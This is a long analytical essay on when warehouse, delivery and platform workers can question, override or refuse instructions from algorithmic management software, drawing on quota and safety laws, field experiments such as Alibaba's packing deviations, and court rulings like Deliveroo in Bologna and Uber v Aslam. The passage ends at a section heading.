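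New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since June 2023, has similar disclosure rules, but its limits on quotas concern breaks and toilet visits rather than safety law in general. Since June 2025, a separate New York law has required large warehouse employers to run programmes to prevent musculoskeletal injuries. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon also have quota laws. Washington's requires quotas to allow time for reaching safety equipment, which should include the picker's stool. *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report on Working Conditions at Amazon* (2024) describes a federal bill that would also ban dangerous quotas and require disclosure, but the bill hadn't become law when the Senate report came out.

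These laws don't give anyone a right to refuse a task. The picker in the example still picks every item the scanner sends her. If she makes 2,448 picks using the stool, the employer can't punish her for the 252 she misses. She doesn't have to prove that she was in danger, only that using the stool left too little time to meet the quota. She can also say so openly, unlike someone who quietly slows down and hopes nobody asks. If she makes only 2,200 picks, the employer can still ask about the 248 that using the stool doesn't explain.

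In California she'd have to connect the stool to a legal safety standard, because a company rule alone may not be enough. A bigger weakness is that the calculation covers time but not wear on the body. If the employer lowers the rate to 270, she can then take every break and use the stool every time, so the quota is probably lawful, yet she'll make 2,430 picks, almost 500 above Elderwand's limit. The United States has no federal ergonomics standard, since Congress repealed one in 2001. California has a rule on repetitive-motion injuries, but it applies only after doctors have diagnosed at least two people doing the same job within a year.

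### Are targets and averages quotas?

Employers object that these laws misdescribe how modern warehouses work. Amazon has repeatedly denied having fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week, and so asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million under AB 701 over two warehouses, and Amazon appealed.

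The objection has some merit. An average gives workers more leeway than a limit on every item, because a worker can take her time over a heavy box and make up the time on paperbacks. A target that nobody enforces also isn't a quota under California's definition, which covers only targets that a worker could be penalized for missing.

Amazon enforces its expectations for speed. It told the Senate HELP Committee that it compares each worker with others doing the same job at the same site and that the slowest 5% may face discipline, although it said dismissals were rare. Because the ranking is relative, if everyone speeds up, the pace needed to stay out of the slowest 5% rises too. In 2020 Amazon flagged only people who were also working at half the expected rate or less. That condition would protect most careful workers, but the committee couldn't establish whether it still applied.

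A moving standard also defeats the purpose of disclosure. An employer can tell a picker on Monday that the bottom 5% are at risk, but neither of them knows how fast the picker must work to stay out of that group.

A doable rate is not necessarily safe either. This week's average includes people who skip the stool and leaves out those who got hurt last year and quit. Averages can also count the breaks they are supposed to allow as working time. One worker had to average 13 seconds between scans over his whole shift, including toilet visits and machine faults. In another case, an employee explained that 48 minutes of idle time came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. The warning did not involve a units-per-hour figure, which is a good reason for laws to cover limits on idle time too, as Minnesota's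 does.

### Heat

Heat makes a given work rate more dangerous. Working muscles produce heat, so someone who works faster gets hotter in the same room. She also sweats more and has less time to drink. Safety guidance therefore recommends more rest as the temperature or the effort goes up. A fixed rate discourages that rest, because a worker who stops to cool down has to do the remaining items faster.

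A worker in Florida told the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon still expected 300 packed items an hour during some of the hottest weather on record. Amazon says that nearly all employees in its North American fulfilment centres work in climate-controlled buildings and that anyone can take a cool-down rest at any time. Both accounts could be true, because the company also runs sorting centres and delivery stations, which its climate-control claim doesn't cover. But the offer of a rest is much less useful if the software counts it as idle time.

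A right to refuse imminent danger can come too late when a work rate injures people slowly. Heatstroke is an imminent danger, but it causes confusion, which may make workers less able to decide to stop when they most need to.

California's rules work better because they apply earlier. Since July 2024, employers there have had to let workers in most indoor workplaces take a cool-down rest whenever they feel they need one, if the temperature is 82°F (28°C) or above. Because this is a safety rule, AB 701 should prevent an employer from enforcing a quota that leaves no time for these rests. If the picker in the example takes three ten-minute rests on a hot day, the most she can pick with the stool falls from 272 items an hour to 256.

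### New South Wales

The New South Wales parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act in February 2026. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Under a new section 21A, a business that uses such a system must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the work it allocates doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. This duty applies even if no worker has refused a task or missed a target.

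The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), as the lower house passed it, requires the business to consider risks including "excessive or unreasonable workloads", excessive or unreasonable performance metrics, surveillance and unlawful discrimination. The upper house then amended the bill, but LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, a lawyers' guide to the final Act, lists the same four concerns.

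This suits slow injuries much better than a right to refuse. A regulator could ask a warehouse operator how many picks its software assigns per shift and what the operator knows about their effect on workers' backs. The state's general safety duty also extends to workers whose activities a business influences or directs, which may include couriers. But the bill gave no figure for "excessive", and "reasonably practicable" leaves room to argue about cost.

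The Act also gives union officials with safety permits a new power to require a business to help them inspect its software when they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*.

By mid-2026 section 21A had not come into force. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says the main provisions can't start until at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on the inspection power, and the regulator still had to consult the public on a draft. In October 2026 a wider Australian safety review proposed new protections from AI, workplace surveillance and extreme heat, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from the ACTU, the country's main union federation.

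Until section 21A starts, a picker in Sydney has to rely on an older right to stop work over a serious risk from "an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". Under that wording, the exposure has to be happening or about to happen, but the illness can come years later, as with asbestos. She could argue that a shift of 2,700 picks is such an exposure. To show that the risk was serious, she'd probably need a study like Elderwand, which her employer is unlikely to give her.

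## Instructions the worker believes are mistaken

A packer gets an on-screen instruction to put a duvet cover in a large box. She thinks the instruction is wrong because she can see that the cover would fold into a medium one, though either box would be safe and legal.

If Owens is right that employees owe obedience even to foolish orders, the packer should use the large box. But her employer presumably wants the parcel packed cheaply and would be happy with the medium one. So a lot depends on whether her judgement is likely to be better than the software's, and researchers have measured this in several workplaces. The people they studied mostly deviated from an instruction or overrode a recommendation without refusing the task, so the results are evidence about how good workers' objections are, and only indirectly about refusal.

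### Better information and awkward instructions

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses in China get instructions from software on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and distinguishes two kinds of departure.

In an information deviation, the worker finds a better solution by using knowledge that the algorithm doesn't take into account. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) explains that Alibaba's packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than the software prescribed, because the software ignored whether an item could be folded or squashed.

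In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out the instruction exactly. The software may have found a way to just fit eleven odd-shaped items into a medium box, but a packer who has to reproduce it by hand may give up and use a large one.

Switching to a larger box was the usual deviation, and deviations made packing slower on average. The researchers therefore designed a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box, and prescribed the larger box from the start. Alibaba tested it for two weeks in 2018 on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, randomly assigning each order to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. (Those are the published paper's figures. Another abstract, on the university page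 of the co-author Van Mieghem, gives 30.1% and 24.5%.)

The fall in switching isn't very surprising, since a worker who already has the larger box has less reason to look for another. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the old instructions were making packing less efficient. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, even though larger boxes may cost more.

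The packers who gave up on a tight box and switched to a larger one were probably saving themselves effort at the company's expense. But together their switches revealed a fault in the software, which chose boxes as if people could pack as neatly as a computer can plan. Alibaba could correct the fault because the switches appeared in its data. An awkward instruction is worth reporting even if the worker should still follow it.

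People can easily mistake a more comfortable way of working for a more efficient one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research in which doctors reordered their tasks to group similar ones. This saved them the mental effort of switching, but may have reduced their productivity in the long run.

For a field experiment with a Japanese drinks company, described in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi developed an algorithm that advised workers on which drinks to stock in vending machines. According to HKUST (2022), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's business school, the workers had a financial incentive to increase sales but weren't willing to follow the advice. Here too, the main reason they gave was that it made more work for them.

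If changing the drinks takes an extra half-hour per machine and the company hasn't allowed for it, a worker can reasonably ask for more time or fewer machines. But that is an objection to the workload, and it doesn't show that the algorithm chose the wrong drinks. Kawaguchi also found that workers followed the advice more readily once the algorithm included their own sales forecasts. The change may have improved the advice, or it may just have made workers feel listened to.

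### When overriding helps

The packers and the vending-machine workers were mostly protecting their own time. Shop buyers and judges have less reason to do that, but they still override software badly on average.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a forecasting tool. Firms often allow this because managers may have information the tool lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, and that this reduced profitability by 5.77%.

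Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on products in decline. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take this to mean that merchants have more of an advantage over the software when it has little sales history to work with. A merchant might hear from garages that the water pump in a new model keeps failing, months before the sales figures show it. If she overrides the software on a part with ten years of sales figures, she may only be remembering how well it used to sell.

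*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found something similar among American judges making bail decisions. When judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events, although the evidence on their reasoning is only suggestive.

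Bail decisions are a hard test of human judgement because a judge has to predict what a stranger will do over several months. A packer can see within seconds whether the duvet cover fits in the box, so her objections about boxes are likely to be right more often than a judge's about bail.

These findings support the rule that a worker has good reason to deviate from an instruction when she has relevant information that the system lacks, and much weaker reason when she merely finds the instruction uncomfortable. One way to apply the rule is to try to name the missing fact. A driver who says "the bridge closed this morning" has named a fact that would change the route if somebody entered it into the planner, while "this is a silly way to go" might be true but includes no fact to enter.

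Sometimes the software lacks a major fact. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, relays an interviewee's account that a company's system kept enforcing performance targets while the warehouse was flooded. Workers there had better information than the software about how fast they could pick orders.

Information about one step can still mislead a worker about the whole plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this with a number θ, the degree to which a person follows the software:

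What actually happens = θ × the software's policy + (1 − θ) × the person's usual practice

The parameter θ measures how often the worker follows the software, from never at 0 to always at 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that following it only some of the time can work better than either extreme but can also work worse than both, and that even rare deviations can make results far worse.

Before a worker changes an instruction that is part of a sequence, she needs some idea of what the later steps depend on. Suppose a loader has stacked a van in the route planner's order, with the last parcels deepest inside. A driver who follows her own order from stop 30 onwards may save a mile of driving but have to dig out a buried parcel at each stop. Her order might have been better if the loader had known about it before stacking the van.

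### Matching people to cases in Peru

A worker may also have information about herself that the software lacks, such as that she has never handled a task like this one. An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency suggests that such information matters, although the people who used it there were mostly managers.

The agency's legal analysts prepare cases against companies accused of breaking environmental rules. A case expires if it isn't finished within nine months of the charges, or twelve with an extension. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in which the agency randomly chose 56 analysts to receive lists of cases from an algorithm and let managers assign cases to another 39. The experiment covered 1,405 cases.

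About 40% of all cases were finished by the end of the year. Cases on the algorithm's lists were about five percentage points less likely to be finished by then, equivalent to roughly 42 of the 833 cases on those lists. The evidence for a real effect is moderate, since a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the method of assignment made no difference. Without adjusting for case and analyst characteristics, the estimate is 4.3 points and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

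The likely explanation is that managers matched hard cases to people who could do them. Experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case when managers assigned the work, but only three points more likely on the algorithm's lists. In the main analysis, nearly all the delay came from complex cases, though another version of the analysis found a weaker pattern.

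The algorithm was quite crude. It shuffled the cases at random among the analysts in each industry, chose the cases each person had time for, and drew up a schedule. It did this 100 times and kept the version with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. It had no data on anyone's writing or legal skill, and when the agency ran it, 34 of the analysts hadn't been hired yet. The experiment therefore compared managers' assignments with random ones selected for their schedule. Software with a record of each analyst's past cases might have done as well as the managers, who also had fewer people than usual to consider.

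The software's schedules were more useful than its choice of analysts. The agency showed analysts suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases, and they were about four percentage points more likely to finish those cases on time. The benefit appeared mainly when a manager had assigned the case.

An analyst who receives a complex mining case in her second week has the kind of information the algorithm lacked, namely that she has never handled a mining case. But she doesn't know whether a colleague is free to take it, and her manager does. She would do better to explain the problem to her manager and ask to swap the case than to refuse it or leave it at the bottom of the pile. Workers often regard software's assignments as fair, but an equal share of the cases does little to help an analyst who can't do hers. She would need a manager who can overrule the algorithm's proposed assignments,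 an arrangement the experiment didn't test.

### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon has such an arrangement in some warehouses and has been arguing with its managers about how often they should overrule the software. Business Insider reported the dispute in July 2026, using internal documents and messages. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), one program calculates how many people each area needs and another recommends moving staff between them. Amazon planned to extend the systems to dozens of North American sites and estimated that they could eventually save hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

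Some managers kept ignoring the recommendations, and some asked engineers to turn the automation off. Their reasons were mixed. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* mentions complaints that the software moved people away from urgent work and didn't account for individual employees' strengths and weaknesses. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) adds that managers thought it overreacted to brief slowdowns. These are claims to have information the software lacks. For example, a manager who knows that a conveyor will restart in five minutes has little reason to send the staff to the other end of the building.

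But managers also wanted to keep extra people in their own areas to protect their output. That's a weaker reason, because those people may be more useful elsewhere, and a manager who can see only one area can't judge that well. Amazon's documents also described managers altering time records to hide hours. A manager who believes the software is wrong about staffing doesn't need to falsify the record, and doing so removes the evidence that could prove her right.

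According to Amazon's documents, good recommendations weren't enough if people could keep changing them, and one document described enforcement as the ultimate goal for 2026. The company told Business Insider that the story's central premise was incorrect. It said it was testing the technology in only a few American warehouses, that managers still made the final decisions and that the problems were neither widespread nor continuing.

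One good argument Amazon gives for enforcement is that if managers change most of the recommendations, nobody can tell how accurate the recommendations were. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe theoretical work in which even a rational person may overrule a machine indefinitely, because she sees a decision's outcome only when she chooses to act.

In 2019, Amazon's BFI4 warehouse used a program called AutoFlow that updated its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. BloombergQuint reports that managers could step in if they saw something go wrong, but mostly had orders not to. The head of the shipping department at the time recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it", even though the department's team could do better than the software at first.

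Under strict enforcement, by contrast, nobody finds out what the managers' changes would have achieved. Amazon could learn more by allowing overrides on randomly chosen shifts and asking managers to record the reason for each override. It could then see whether overrides made for "conveyor restarting" led to better results than those made for "need more people".

The result also matters to pickers. A picker who thinks a move is pointless can tell her manager, who may currently be able to cancel it. If the system enforced every move, the manager might agree with her but be unable to cancel the move.

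### How often an objection is right

If the software is usually right, even a worker with good judgement will often be wrong when she objects. Suppose 5% of instructions are mistaken, and a worker objects to 80% of the mistaken ones and only 10% of the correct ones. That would be an impressive record for most people, but about 70% of her objections would still be wrong.

Out of 1,000 instructions given to a worker, 50 are mistaken and 950 are correct. She objects to 40 of the mistaken ones and 95 of the correct ones, so only about 30% of her 135 objections are right. Although she is good at spotting mistakes, most of her objections are wrong because correct instructions are so much more common.

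She may still be right to refuse, because carrying out a mistaken instruction may do much more harm than a needless refusal. If she refuses every time she objects, she prevents 40 mistakes but also refuses 95 correct instructions. That is worthwhile only if carrying out a mistaken instruction does more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as much harm as refusing a correct one.

In general, let *b* be the share of instructions that are mistaken, *h* the share of mistaken instructions the worker objects to, and *f* the share of correct instructions she objects to. The chance that an objection is right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), and the break-even cost ratio is (1 − *b*)*f* / *bh*. The table keeps *b* at 5% and varies the reason for objecting. Its percentages are invented.

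| Why the worker objects | Mistaken instructions she objects to | Correct instructions she objects to | Objections that are right | Refusing pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is awkward | 10% | 10% | 5% | 19 times a needless refusal |
| It seems wrong to her | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.4 times a needless refusal |
| She knows a specific fact the system lacks | 50% | 1% | 72% | 0.4 times a needless refusal |

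In the first row, correct and mistaken instructions are equally likely to be awkward, so awkwardness doesn't help her tell them apart. In the last row, she objects only when she can name a fact, so she misses half of the mistakes, but most of her objections are right. False alarms affect the result so strongly because correct instructions outnumber mistaken ones 19 to 1.

The result also depends on how often the software is wrong. If 20% of its instructions are mistaken, as might happen in the first weeks after a company installs it, the worker in the middle row is right about two-thirds of the times she objects. Refusing is then worthwhile even if following a mistaken instruction does only half as much harm as refusing a correct one. A worker who learned to distrust a bad route planner in January may be far too suspicious of it in June if it has improved.

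Refusing an instruction at a packing bench would rarely make sense, because most mistakes there cost little. A box one size too big wastes some cardboard, while a refusal holds up the parcel. But some software errors are very expensive. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A warehouse worker who sees forty power drills going out at a penny each has a very good reason to hold the order for ten minutes, even though there may be a promotion she hasn't heard about.

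A mistaken instruction usually harms the company, but refusing it may lower the worker's score. A worker who considers only her own interests will therefore obey many instructions that the company would rather she questioned.

### Asking for a check

The calculation so far covers only obeying and refusing, but the worker can often ask someone first. Suppose she objects to an instruction and, as in the middle row of the table, has a 30% chance of being right. A mistaken instruction would waste 30 minutes of work, and a needless refusal would waste ten. Her expected loss is about nine minutes if she obeys and about seven if she refuses. Calling a supervisor who can find out the answer would take only two minutes.

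In this example, calling the supervisor is worthwhile unless she is wrong more than about 30% of the time. If she is wrong one time in ten, the expected time lost rises to about 3.6 minutes, which is still much less than if the worker obeys or refuses without asking.

The dispatcher needs information of her own. If she only reads the instruction back from the same software, the worker loses two minutes and learns nothing. She is much more useful if she can call another driver or look at a traffic camera.

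A good question includes what the worker knows and a proposed alternative: "The sign here says Mill Bridge is closed, but the route goes over it. Shall I use the ring road?" The dispatcher can answer that in a few seconds. She can also correct the map so that the next driver isn't sent over the closed bridge.

When a worker questions an instruction, the company may confirm it. A bridge the worker believes is closed may have reopened an hour ago, or the company may have a reason that it doesn't want to explain. If the task is lawful and harmless, an employee should then normally do it, and most of the responsibility for any mistake lies with whoever confirmed the instruction.

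Checking with a supervisor isn't always worth the delay. A packer who called one about every doubtful box would hold up the line to save a few pence of cardboard. For small, repeated decisions, the employer should tell workers in advance what they may change, for instance that packers may use any smaller box that closes properly. A packer can then use what she knows without asking, and the system can record which box she chose.

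A courier with thirty seconds to accept an offer usually can't get a question answered in time. If she thinks the app has put the restaurant on the wrong street, she can accept and report the error afterwards, because the worst likely result is a short walk. But if she has already gone to the same wrong address twice this week, she has a specific fact that the system evidently lacks and can sensibly decline.

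## What refusing costs and who protects the refuser

A courier who declines an order because the app has the wrong address loses the fee. Her acceptance rate may also fall, which would reduce the number of offers she gets the next day. She may therefore be unable to afford to decline, even though the app allows it.

A worker's contract and the law determine whether she is permitted to refuse a task, but whether she can afford to depends on the fee, what the company does after a refusal and how much money she has. An engineer with a year's savings can afford to refuse an order that her contract obliges her to follow. French law lets couriers turn down a delivery without penalty, but many can't afford to. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour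 after expenses. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they couldn't afford one. A worker that poor may accept a job she thinks is dangerous rather than lose one fee.

### How companies attach costs to refusal

The mildest way to discourage refusals is to reward workers for accepting tasks. DoorDash, an American delivery platform, long reserved its Top Dasher status for couriers who accepted at least 70% of their offers and met some other conditions. Top Dashers could start work whenever they liked, while other couriers might have to book a slot or wait for a busy period. DoorDash has said that it doesn't close accounts over a low acceptance rate. But it separately counts the orders a courier accepts and then abandons, and she can lose her account if there are too many. Abandoning an order because of a hazard she discovers only on arrival, such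 as a broken staircase, could therefore count against her.

With a threshold like this, what a courier loses by refusing one order depends on her recent record. Suppose the app counts her last 100 offers and she has accepted exactly 70. If she declines the next one and an accepted order drops out of the count, she falls to 69 and loses her status. A colleague at 85 could decline the same order and lose only the fee. A courier who expects occasional dangerous offers therefore has a reason to accept some badly paid ones, so that she can decline a dangerous one without losing her status.

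Losing a bonus costs a worker as much as paying a fine of the same size. A platform that pays $20 an hour and deducts $2 for a low acceptance rate pays the same as one that offers $18 and adds $2 for a high rate, though the bonus sounds much better.

A platform can also send fewer or worse offers after a refusal, which is harder for the worker to detect. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on Taskrabbit and Upwork who can in theory choose their work, yet stay for months while invitations from clients dry up. Search rankings and ratings affect who gets those invitations. A freelancer who turns down three jobs in March and gets no invitations in April can't tell whether the refusals lowered her ranking or April is a slow month.

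Warehouse workers who refuse a task are usually penalised for the idle time that follows. Amazon uses the term "time off task" for periods when a worker's scanner records no activity. In 2022 the news site Motherboard published details of the policy at the company's Staten Island warehouse, taken from documents in a labour case. A worker could get a written warning for 30 minutes off task in one day, and could be fired for two hours in one day or for 30 minutes on each of three days within a year. Amazon had said in 2021 that it would start averaging the time over a longer period, so the rules may well be milder now. Under the rules in those documents, a picker who waited 35 minutes beside a leaning rack for a supervisor could have been given a warning unless somebody corrected the record.

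Deactivation is the most serious penalty a worker risks by refusing a task. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that algorithms had locked nearly a third of the platform workers the organisation surveyed in Texas out of an account at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing, so roughly one respondent in seven had been locked out by mistake. The survey is weak evidence of how often platforms deactivate workers for refusing tasks, because it covers deactivation for any reason, including customer complaints, and people with a grievance are more likely to respond.

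In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers described taking rides they thought unsafe because they feared that declining would hurt their ratings and might lead to them losing their accounts. If the rules are vague and a driver has heard of colleagues losing their accounts, she may accept such a ride even on a platform that never penalises declining.

Lindsey Cameron followed ride-hailing drivers for seven years for *The Making of the “Good Bad” Job* (2024), and many told her that they liked the work and found choice in it. The app divides the job into small steps, and at nearly every step the driver decides something, such as whether to take a trip or drive towards a busy area. Cameron argues that these choices are frequent but narrow. A driver can turn down a trip, but she can't negotiate the fare or the rule that lowers her standing for refusing. Whether drivers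 followed the app's nudges or manipulated the app, they came to see themselves as skilful and put effort into the platform's aims.

Cameron thinks this sense of choice can hide what is wrong with the job. The drivers' own opinion still deserves some weight, because being able to skip a trip to the airport is worth something even if the driver loses a few points for it. But a driver can make many small choices each day and still be unable to risk the penalty for refusing a dangerous trip.

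### The Bologna ruling

An Italian court examined one of these systems in a case that three unions brought against Deliveroo. Each Monday, riders booked their shifts for the following week. The best-ranked riders could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., when many of the good shifts had gone. The ranking depended on how often a rider missed a booked session without cancelling at least 24 hours in advance, and how often she worked at the busiest times, on weekend evenings.

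On 31 December 2020 the Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system was discriminatory. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The ruling did not require proof that the company meant to punish strikers. A rule that treats everyone alike can still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification, and Italian law extends this protection to union activity. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, although the company had already stopped using the system.

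Deliveroo essentially argued that its software had no information about why a rider was absent. The court answered that this was the company's choice. The system already made exceptions for some absences, such as those after an accident during a shift or a fault in the app, so Deliveroo could have made more.

This ruling is the best answer so far to a company that defends a penalty by pointing out that it applies to every refusal alike. But it comes from one lower court, covers missed shifts rather than declined orders, and depends on discrimination law. A rider who strikes, or perhaps one who won't deliver for an arms company because she is a pacifist, can argue that the ranking penalises her beliefs. A rider who declines a delivery because the hill is icy belongs to no protected group and would need a safety law instead.

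### When it pays to accept the danger

A worker who considers only her own interests should refuse a risky assignment when

*p* × *H* > *w* + *q* × *L*

The left side is the cost of the risk, where *p* is the chance that the task harms her and *H* is what the harm would cost her. The right side is the cost of refusing. She certainly loses the pay, *w*, and has a chance, *q*, of a penalty that costs her *L*.

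Suppose a driver is offered $8 to deliver across a flooded road. She puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a thousand and its cost to her at $100,000, so the expected cost of accepting is $100. If she refuses, she loses the $8 and thinks there is a 5% chance that the platform will close her account. Finding equivalent work would take five weeks, and she earns $600 a week, so losing the account would cost her $3,000 (*L*). The expected cost of refusing is therefore $8 + 5% of $3,000, or $158, and she accepts. Without the penalty she would refuse, because the $100 expected cost of an accident exceeds the $8 fee.

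All these numbers are invented, but varying them shows how easily the answer changes.

| Change to the example | Cost of the risk | Cost of refusing | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $158 | Accept |
| The platform never penalises refusal | $100 | $8 | Refuse |
| The chance of a penalty falls to 1% | $100 | $38 | Refuse |
| The platform restores her account after two weeks (*L* = $1,200) | $100 | $68 | Refuse |
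| The platform restores it after two weeks, but the fee is $45 | $100 | $105 | Accept |

The penalty raises the highest risk of the accident she should accept on a delivery from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 630, which is roughly twenty times as high. It has this effect even if the platform never mentions floods, and probably nobody there has thought about them.

A higher fee, like a penalty, increases what a worker loses by refusing. If nine couriers refuse a delivery because of an unlit staircase and the fee rises, the danger becomes worth accepting for somebody, even though the increase looks generous. Raising the fee may be fine when a job is merely tedious, but it's a poor way to deal with a staircase that the platform could have investigated.

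The driver has only seconds to guess *p* and *q*. A platform could lower her estimate of *q* at little cost by publishing a clear rule that it never penalises safety refusals, and keeping to it. To a courier who hasn't eaten today, eight dollars may well matter more than a small chance of losing $3,000 next month.

The formula leaves out harm to other people. If the driver's van could hit a cyclist in the flood, the harm to the cyclist doesn't appear in *H* unless the driver expects to pay for it, so she might profit from accepting a job she ought to refuse. A worker who cares about other people can add their expected harm to the left side. But she alone still bears the whole cost on the right side, so a platform's penalty falls hardest on people who refuse for somebody else's sake.

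### How the freedom to decline can cost a worker her rights

Companies often cite the decline button as evidence that their couriers are self-employed, because a person who can turn down any task looks more like a business choosing its customers than an employee following orders. If a court agrees, the courier loses most of the rights that would protect her from punishment for refusing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted much of this reasoning in April 2020, in an order about a courier known as B who delivered parcels for the British company Yodel. B could refuse parcels, set a maximum number, hire a substitute and work for Yodel's competitors, though in practice B had worked only for Yodel. The court said that EU working-time law doesn't treat someone with all these freedoms as a worker, provided that the independence isn't fictitious and no relationship of subordination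 exists. These conditions matter because a courier who loses her best shifts whenever she refuses a parcel could argue that her independence is fictitious.

The UK Supreme Court considered penalties for refusing trips in *Uber v Aslam* in 2021. Uber had told its London drivers that they should accept at least 80% of trip requests, and the app could log drivers off for ten minutes if they turned down several in a row. The judges treated this as one of several signs that Uber controlled the drivers, along with its power to set fares. They also held that a right to turn down some work doesn't stop someone from being a worker, as long as that person must do some amount of it.

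A platform that penalises workers for declining tasks creates evidence against its own claim that they are independent. The European Commission's first draft of the Platform Work Directive, in 2021, listed restrictions on the freedom to refuse tasks, including through sanctions, as one sign that a platform controls the work. The final directive dropped the list and left the signs of control to be defined in national law.

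A courier who wins employee status gains much better protection against dismissal, but she must also obey lawful and reasonable orders, so she can't turn down a delivery because the fare is low. Some couriers would rather keep the option to decline. British "worker" status is a compromise that gives Uber's drivers minimum-wage and safety rights and still lets them decline some trips.

### Why companies penalise refusal

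Delivery companies have a fairly strong case for discouraging some refusals. A customer who orders a hot meal has paid to get it soon. If nine couriers each let a thirty-second offer run out, the food sits for four and a half minutes before a tenth sees the job. A warehouse manager could also reasonably want to stop workers from passing their worst tasks to each other, as happens when an Amazon picker logs out to avoid a bad route and a colleague gets it.

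The more serious worry is that selective refusals leave some customers without service. *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge, Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) tested for this using nearly 1,500 rides in Seattle and Boston. In Boston, Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names as on those with white-sounding names. Uber showed the name only after the driver had accepted, so drivers who wanted to avoid a passenger had to cancel. In September 2025 the US Department of Justice sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs. Uber disputed the allegation.

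A right to refuse for any reason would protect those drivers as well as the one at the flooded road. But an acceptance rate is a bad way to detect discrimination. If 5% of a driver's requests come from wheelchair users, and she declines all of those and accepts the rest, her acceptance rate is still 95%. A careful driver could easily have a lower rate in a bad winter. The company would learn more by comparing which passengers each driver refuses, and it already has that data.

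Companies could also object that workers would abuse an exemption for danger, and some surely would. If pressing an "unsafe" button protected a courier's score, some couriers would press it to avoid long trips and heavy bags. A platform could check a sample of the reports and penalise false ones. If six couriers who don't know each other report the same stairs, it hardly needs to check. The reports would also give the platform a list of dangerous addresses.

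Higher pay is the natural remedy when couriers refuse jobs over distance or weight. A company that raises the fee for delivering to a fourth-floor flat doesn't need to punish couriers for avoiding it. Companies dislike raising fees because penalties are cheaper for them, partly because the courier pays.

### Laws that protect declining

A few laws expressly let platform workers turn down tasks. France's 2019 mobility law covers ride-hailing drivers and couriers who deliver on two- or three-wheeled vehicles. They may refuse a proposed trip without penalty, and the platform can't end their contract for refusing one or more. The platform must also tell them the distance and minimum price when it offers a trip, so they can judge the offer. In the formula, the law should bring *q* close to zero, but it doesn't change *w*, which is the difficulty for someone earning €4 an hour.

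California's protection is narrower. Under Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, a platform can treat its drivers as independent contractors only if it meets several conditions. One is that it doesn't require drivers to accept any specific request to keep access to the app. The platform therefore can't close a driver's account because she refused a particular trip, but the condition doesn't clearly stop it from lowering her tier, withholding a bonus or moving her down the queue.

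Seattle's 2022 ordinance on pay for app-based workers lets them reject any offer, any type of offer or any proportion of offers. The company may not take adverse action against them for it, which includes offering them less desirable work. On paper, this protects a courier from almost every cost except the lost fee. But she still has to find out that her offers got worse and connect the change to her refusals, which is difficult when only the company can see everyone's offers.

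### California's SB 947

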